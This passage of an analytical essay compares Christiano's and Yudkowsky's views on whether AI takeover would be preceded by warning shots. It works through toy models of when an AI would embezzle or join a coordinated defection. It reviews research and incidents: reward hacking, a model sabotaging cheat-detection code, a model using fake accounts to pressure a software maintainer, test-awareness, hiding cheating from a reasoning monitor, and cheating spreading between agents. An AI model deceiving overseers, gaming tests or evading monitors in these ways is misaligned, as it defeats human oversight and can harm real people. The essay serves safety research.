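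But Shah was also talking about smaller offences, such as an AI that embezzles from the company it runs. On the same assumptions, he gave about 90% odds of a warning on that scale. For each offence, there is a threshold for how likely the AI must be to get away with it before it should try. Suppose undetected embezzlement is worth 50 to an AI, honest work 40, and getting caught −10. It should steal if its chance of getting away with it exceeds 83%. If the chance is 95%, it steals, and people discover about fifty of every thousand such thefts. A more patient AI would also count the loss of its later chance at a takeover. If that makes getting caught worth −200, the threshold rises to 96%, and it stays honest. Whether small crimes give people warning therefore depends not just on similarity, but also on how far ahead the AI plans and how well it judges its chances.

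The model so far treats p as unaffected by what the other systems do, but in Christiano's story it depends on how many have already defected. Suppose a lone defector has a 10% chance of success and each additional defector adds eight percentage points. None of the ten varied systems will go first, since even the most willing needs a 17% chance. Then a war or a blackout raises every system's chance by ten points. The first system now has a 20% chance, so it defects. That raises the second system's chance to 28%, and it needs only 25%, so it defects too. The third then has a 36% chance and needs 33%, and so on until the last system, which has a 92% chance and needs slightly less.

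Variety therefore doesn't guarantee a warning. People get a warning shot only if they stop the first defector before the second joins. Otherwise, they get a cascade. Identical systems might not even need the shock. If each one expects the others to decide as it does, it can compare its 50% threshold with the 82% chance of success they would have together.

### Christiano's 2022 list

In June 2022, Yudkowsky set out his case for pessimism in the post "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Agreement 7 is that there is "a good chance" that an AI catastrophe looks like an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity for people to resist. He thought AI might go from being used only for research to controlling armed robots everywhere in less than a year. He also agreed that there might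 be no clear alarm beforehand.

One of Christiano's main disagreements with Yudkowsky was about whether AI systems would hide their abilities. Yudkowsky often describes systems that avoid impressive work while they lie in wait. Christiano answered that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training selects strongly against a system that holds back. He argued that by the time an AI can design molecular machines, other AIs will have done something only slightly less impressive. If he is right, people will at least know roughly how capable their systems are. The argument works best for abilities that developers train and measure. An AI could still underperform on a task that nobody had trained it to do, or on one where nobody could tell a poor answer from a good one.

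Training that selects against hidden ability does not also select against hidden motives. An AI can do its best on every training task for the sake of a later aim, as in Christiano's 2019 paperclip example. He grants this again in his agreement 15, writing that past some level of capability a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to perform well in training. His argument against Yudkowsky therefore leaves the treacherous turn possible, and mainly makes it less likely that the AI has secret technology far beyond anything people have seen.

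Christiano's other important objection was that people could learn from failures before the stakes became irreversible. He accepted that they must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible. But he accused Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant that nothing people learn beforehand will help. He argued that researchers could build small models of alignment failures and study them, including cases in which an AI changes its behaviour to look aligned. He thought the institutional problem was worse than the scientific one, because companies could build profitable products without solving alignment and nothing would force them to stop.

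Yudkowsky's first phase, in which an AI plots openly, seems to give researchers something to study, but he doubted that what they learned would carry over. In his talk with Tallinn, he predicted that developers would keep trying fixes until one appeared to work on harder cases, and that it would then fail when it mattered. Christiano replied in the 2022 post that developers do not have to go from weak AI to strong AI in one step, since they can keep training it as it improves. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of growing intelligence. But an AI's opportunities also change, and developers cannot safely give it a real chance to take over the world as a test. They have to rely on simulated chances, which a capable AI may recognise as simulated.

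Christiano also responded to the worry that AI systems would conspire. He argued that developers do not need to trust an AI's reasons for reporting another AI, because they can train it to find convincing flaws in the other's proposals and keep the versions that do it well. This check could break up a joint defection early. It works only where people can recognise a genuine flaw, a limit he had also placed on automated auditors in 2019.

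### Forecasts and the 2025 book

The two men made a few forecasts that events have since tested. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, though neither solved the sixth problem. Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability, so a neutral observer should double the odds on his view relative to Christiano's. Christiano had also guessed in 2021 that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach under $10 million a year and then double annually, which implies at most about $160 million by 2025. Late that year, Anthropic announced that its own coding tool was earning revenue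 at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. AI coding clearly became valuable faster than Christiano expected, but this does not clearly favor Yudkowsky, who had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two would surprise him much. Both results are evidence about how quickly AI gets better at useful work, but they are almost no evidence about defection, since an AI that plans to turn on people could earn the same medal and revenue as one that never would.

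Yudkowsky has not softened his conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Soares published in September 2025, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. The book argues that engineers can practise only on AI too weak to do this, and that their methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, MIRI's president, talked with Mounk about the point at which people could no longer contain such an AI. He also talked with the podcast host Jim Rutt about a treaty to ban the race to superintelligence.

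The book's main scenario is less sudden than the deaths within seconds that Yudkowsky described in 2021. An AI called Sable hides its intentions, copies itself out of the company that made it, and works in secret through people and other machines. It is not superintelligent at first, and for a time it still needs human industry. By the time people could understand what is happening, they can no longer stop it. Sable has to go undetected for a long time, and Christiano's best objection is that weaker systems would probably have tried something similar earlier and failed.

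## Christiano's 2023 forecast and the evidence up to late 2026

Researchers can partly test whether weaker systems misbehave openly before stronger ones can take over. Christiano made predictions about this in a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. In the route to catastrophe he considered most likely, AI systems become able to take over, some acquire a motive to do so, and then many act at once. He called these conclusions speculative and put their likelihood in the "tens of percent".

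### Three steps to a takeover

The first step does not require AI systems to have bad intentions. Christiano imagined a world in which AI runs factories and data centres, writes most code, handles complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. People no longer understand these domains well enough to judge how an AI makes decisions, so they train it on results. Other AI systems do most of the monitoring. He thought AI systems acting together could probably take over such a world, though in some futures they never try and things go well. He did not think AI systems had this ability in 2023. If every deep-learning system of the time had turned on people at once, he said, "we'd probably be OK".

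Training on results can supply the motive. An AI can raise its score by corrupting the measurement, which is called reward hacking. Christiano described a range of ways to do it. In the mildest cases, the AI flatters or deceives the person who gives the score. In more serious ones, it writes code that exploits the tests, creates false logs to hide its errors, or tampers with the computers an investigator would rely on. In the most extreme case, AI systems disempower humanity, and then nobody can lower their scores. He also mentioned AI systems with unrelated aims, like the paperclip policy in his 2019 example.

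If people catch an AI in a milder failure, such as disabling a server, and give it a low score, it might learn to stop doing such things or to make sure that nobody gives it a low score for them. Either lesson would prevent another low score, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would produce.

The score may not settle this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose honest work earns 80 points, an undetected cheat 100 and a detected cheat nothing. An AI that never cheats averages 80. An AI that always cheats and gets caught half the time averages 50, so training discourages it. An AI that cheats only on the 5% of tasks where nobody will notice averages 81, so training slightly favours it. If the training tasks include no such opportunities, this last AI also averages 80, and training favours neither it nor the AI that never cheats.

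Christiano doubted that failures would climb steadily from flattery to takeover, because for an AI that wants to avoid a low score in the end, any cheat that people will later discover is a mistake. He expected systems to make some of these mistakes and then either reform or become more careful. But he said that if the problem was real, people would probably get clear experimental evidence of it in advance. He thought some crazy behaviour outside the laboratory was very likely, though he would be surprised if AI seized a country first. He worried that people would simply train each failure away, which might teach an AI that its next attempt has "got to be bigger".

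In the third step, many systems fail together. A single misbehaving AI is usually not a disaster, because others oppose it or alert people. Christiano compared the situation to a revolt, which has two stable states: either every AI behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebel, or every AI joins in because it expects the others to join. A war could move the world from the first state to the second, as in the cascade he described in 2019. The systems might also tell one another that the time was right. The easier a joint takeover becomes, the fewer defectors it takes to start one. This partly answers Ngo's question about coordination, since each system needs only a belief about what the others will do, but Christiano did not say how many systems would be enough.

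### The April 2023 estimates

Two months after the talk, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. That included a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, and a 7% chance that those systems would not, but would build smarter ones that eventually did. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He thought almost all the takeover risk fell within those ten years, so roughly half of the 46% comes from other causes.

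He also estimated that the 15% would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. No single experiment could refute estimates this loose, but experiments can help answer the open questions he said they depended on, such as whether an AI would pretend to be aligned during training.

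Christiano joined the US government's AI safety institute in 2024. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) links to several statements by people who think the risk of losing control is now urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon, including Christiano's September 2026 statement on joining the OpenAI board. However, the probabilities and the account of joint failure are best read as his views in 2023.

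### Early misbehaviour

The laboratory evidence came within three years, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

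Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It had learned to behave in the kind of situation where people had corrected it. This outcome lies between Christiano's two possibilities, because the model had not reformed everywhere but had not necessarily learned to avoid getting caught either. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated almost every time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

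The study supports Christiano's prediction of experimental evidence, but the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks on which cheating worked, so it cannot show how often ordinary training has this effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat and sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar tasks, but did not become more broadly misaligned.

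In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a test of its hacking skills. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

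Mythos 5 may have thought that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned this way, but that its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

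Anthropic had separately found four cases in which its models got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as severe.

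These incidents resemble the clumsy failures Christiano expected, in which an AI deceives or attacks someone to finish a task and people find out. They are evidence against the idea that nothing visible happens before a takeover. But Yudkowsky had also expected a phase of open plotting, and thought people would fail to make good use of the warning.

It is still unclear whether they have wasted it. Cotra writes that after the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). This is a stronger response than Christiano predicted in 2023, when he guessed that people would carry on even if a language model threatened to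 murder a user's family. But slowing down helps only if developers use the time to find out why the models misbehaved.

### Reform or concealment

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, reported an attempt to train such behaviour away. Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models written principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

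But the models often recognised that they were being tested. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited their written reasoning to make them more aware of the test, and more when the researchers removed this awareness. So some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes it is doing real work.

Suppose the training taught o3 only to spot tests, and o3 behaves perfectly whenever it spots one but takes covert actions 13% of the time otherwise. It would have to recognise about 97% of the tests to bring the overall rate down to 0.4%. Recognising that many would be difficult, so some of the improvement was probably real. It becomes easier as models get better at recognising tests.

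There are signs that they are doing so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which a model internally treats the audit as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32–36% for three earlier models. In cheema's view, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Christiano's question also came up after the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test.

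In at least one experiment, correcting a model clearly led it to conceal its misbehaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalised the model in training for signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intent. This is very close to what Yudkowsky told Tallinn would happen if developers trained an AI against every bad thought they could detect. However, the researchers discovered the concealment, and in a model that posed little danger, which is the kind of study Christiano said people could do in time. Which view is right depends on whether researchers will still notice concealment when a model is better at hiding than they are at checking.

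### What training selects for

A model's score doesn't show whether the model is pursuing the score itself or what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, while the automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows what the grader rewards or what the leaders value.

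In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. The measure of interest is

gap = (promises broken when the grader wants the task done) − (promises broken when the grader wants honesty).

For a version of o3 from late in a training run without safety training, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, they were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The late version had also broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style, but their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

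The researchers put these beliefs into training documents rather than each task's instructions, partly because a capable model may recognise the instructions as a test. In one example, a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

These results support Christiano's claim that training a model on outcomes can make it pursue the score. They also show that this tendency grows during training, when developers can measure it. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both an AI that wants approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim. The first might cheat whenever cheating would gain approval, and so get caught fairly often, while the second might wait years for a chance to take over. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two, although this distinction matters most for a treacherous turn.

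The study also suggests why correction might fail. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of it, argues that training against misbehaviour may change what a model believes the grader rewards without changing its underlying preferences. The tested models had no safety training, so the numbers do not describe the products OpenAI released.

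### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these experiments study one model at a time, but Christiano's third step depends on how systems respond to one another. Vaid tested a small version of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to cheat and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

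Cheating still spread when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did when it was labelled as accepted.

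This resembles Christiano's two stable states. The agents' abilities and instructions stayed the same, but most switched from obeying the rule to breaking it once they saw another agent break it successfully. However, they had little to fear from breaking it, whereas an AI in Christiano's story holds back because the others might crush it, and joins a revolt to gain power. Vaid's agents were copying a way to pass a test they could not pass honestly. The rule-breaking also didn't last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

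One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Ngo had hoped that different systems would police one another, and a mixed group that included such a model might do so. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

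The experiments make a cascade more plausible, but they don't make a silent one more likely. People can see when a third of the agents in a network cheat in a shared record. Yudkowsky and Hubinger worried about systems that would all wait to act until they could win, but Vaid's agents had no reason to wait.

### Safety that rests on limited capability

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely, though the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that its rating had risen from "very low" to "low". In METR's October review of that conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards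 and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

In the 2023 talk's terms, METR's main reason for reassurance is that the first step has not happened yet. That is little evidence about the second step, because an AI that would later make a treacherous turn would also behave well while weak. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on this point.

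The limit on capability is also hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 that June, it judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's hardest tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its own safety argument, including that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and that the relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".
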